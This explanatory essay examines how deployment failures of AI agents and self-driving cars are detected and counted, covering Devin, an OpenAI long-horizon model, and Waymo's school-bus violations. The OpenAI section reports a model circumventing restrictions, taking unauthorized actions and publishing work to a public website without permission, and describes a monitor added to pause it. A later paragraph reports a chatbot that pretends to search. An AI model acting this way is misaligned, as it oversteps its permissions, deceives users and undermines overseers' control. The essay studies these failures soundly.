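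The tasks weren't a representative sample of software engineering. At least seven of the 14 failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, two tools that most programmers don't use but that this team uses heavily in its routine work. Devin struggled with the team's internal tools even though Husain and colleagues had given it plenty of documentation for them. One would expect such failures on inputs that are rare in training data, although the report can't establish that as the cause.

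Three successes in 20 is a rate of 15%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 38%. That rate is close to Devin's benchmark score. The match may be luck, since the tasks and product versions differed, but the benchmark was a better guide to the team's experience than the videos were.

Coding agents have advanced a lot since then, as METR's time horizons show, and Devin has improved too. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) reports that developers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests (proposed code changes), up from 34% a year earlier. Some of that rise could have come from customers learning which jobs to give it. Cognition acknowledges that Devin still can't handle ambiguous projects on its own and usually does worse when requirements change partway through.

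### OpenAI's long-horizon model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes failures that OpenAI caught during limited internal use of a general-purpose model designed to work unaided for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI had run its usual pre-deployment tests, but they hadn't revealed these failures.

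During internal use, the model sometimes took unauthorized actions. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get past it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together led to something a user wouldn't have approved. OpenAI noticed these incidents while monitoring the model and paused access.

Short tests are poorly suited to finding such failures, because small risks accumulate over a long task. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long rollouts. If the risk rises as a task goes on, compounding the failure rate from a short test will underestimate the risk over the whole task.

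OpenAI used the failures it had observed to develop adversarial evaluations, and it reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behavior in real use. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long rollouts, after which the model followed them for longer. But OpenAI doesn't say that it used the incidents themselves as training data. Training on a general weakness behind several failures might carry over better to cases that haven't happened yet than training on the failures themselves, but OpenAI published no figures that would show whether it did.

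OpenAI also added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can pause it. The company tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. However, the test provides little evidence about other kinds of failure, because it only included tasks with known failures. The model also didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behavior, partly because its actions vary randomly between runs.

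The company then restored limited internal access. On July 20, it said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. Outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from this without knowing how many tasks the model did in that time.

OpenAI argues more broadly that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers should begin with limited, monitored use and be ready to stop. The incidents support the claim about tests. But the recommended approach depends on noticing problems before they do damage, and even limited internal use didn't fully contain this model. In one case, the model submitted its work to a public website without permission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but outsiders had already seen it and used its approach in their own work.

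### Waymo and stopped school buses

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because their makers file public defect reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo's system had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Few language models have a comparable record of monitored use.

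US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In late 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on too soon. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and after the release, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and move.

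The earlier software had driven those 100 million miles, so they couldn't reveal a fault that the August release introduced.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. A news report about a Waymo passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta that day led NHTSA to open an investigation in October. The Atlanta case also prompted the Austin school district to check its camera footage, and it found violations that its bus drivers had never reported. By December the district had video of 20 violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

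Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. In December, Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all already updated. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools.

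By late January 2026, Waymo cars had committed at least four more violations in Austin since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of them. On January 12, a Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

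That failure had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall, so the November update could have worked as intended and still not prevented it. Some earlier violations may also have had other causes. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, which suggests that at least one came before the August release. Developers who fix one cause of failure in a slice still need to retest the whole slice.

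Waymo also worked with the Austin district to collect data on the buses' light patterns under various conditions, according to a company statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This resembles hard-case mining and might help a car recognize active signals without human help. Waymo said it was reviewing the results but did not say whether it would train on them.

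On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it.

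Waymo claims 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The school bus failures don't contradict these overall figures. Stopped school buses account for a tiny part of all driving, and passing one illegally seldom causes a crash, so the fault would hardly affect the crash rate. It could still cause severe harm, because children may be crossing the road.

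### Missing totals and reporting bias

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which the system could have failed. Case reports usually give only the number of failures. The calculation goes wrong even for the school bus cases, which are unusually well documented.

In the roughly 20 weeks to mid-January 2026, Austin counted 24 violations by Waymo cars for illegally passing school buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000, the rate is between one violation in 1,700 encounters and one in 7,500. But the true failure rate could be many times higher, because Waymo's figure covers the whole country rather than just Austin, and Waymo doesn't say how many of those buses had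 their stop arms out.

Comparing the cars with human drivers is just as difficult. Waymo points out that people in Austin had been passing school buses illegally over 10,000 times a year. At the rate of those 20 weeks, its cars would commit about 48 violations in a ten-month school year, or roughly 0.5% as many. They would therefore have a lower violation rate than human drivers only if they made up more than about 0.5% of the traffic that meets stopped buses.

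The number of recorded failures also depends on how closely anyone monitors for them. Austin's school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News, and without them it might have believed there was no problem. A city with no cameras and no reports may have just as many violations. Even crashes are hard to count. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that Austin recorded two collisions involving self-driving cars in 2024, while the Tribune's own tally of federal figures came to somewhat fewer than two dozen.

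Publicity can also raise the number of reports while the failure rate falls, because more people search for a failure once it is in the news. This may partly explain why most of the incidents in NHTSA's new inquiry came after the update. The period after the update was also far longer than the roughly two months between the August release's wide deployment and the update.

Severe mistakes are more likely to be reported publicly than mild ones. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 mild mistakes and 10 severe ones, and people report 1% of the mild mistakes and 90% of the severe ones. That produces reports of 10 mild mistakes and 9 severe ones, so nearly half of the reported mistakes are severe, compared with about 1% of all mistakes.

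Users rarely report failures they can't see. In calculator hacking, for example, the chatbot only pretends to search, but the user receives an ordinary-looking answer and sees no reason to complain. OpenAI could find that behavior in its logs, but user complaints would probably not have revealed it.

Of these four cases, only the Devin test gives a failure rate, because Husain and colleagues listed every task they tried, including the ones that worked. If they had published only the 14 failures, readers couldn't have told whether Devin had attempted 20 tasks or 2,000.
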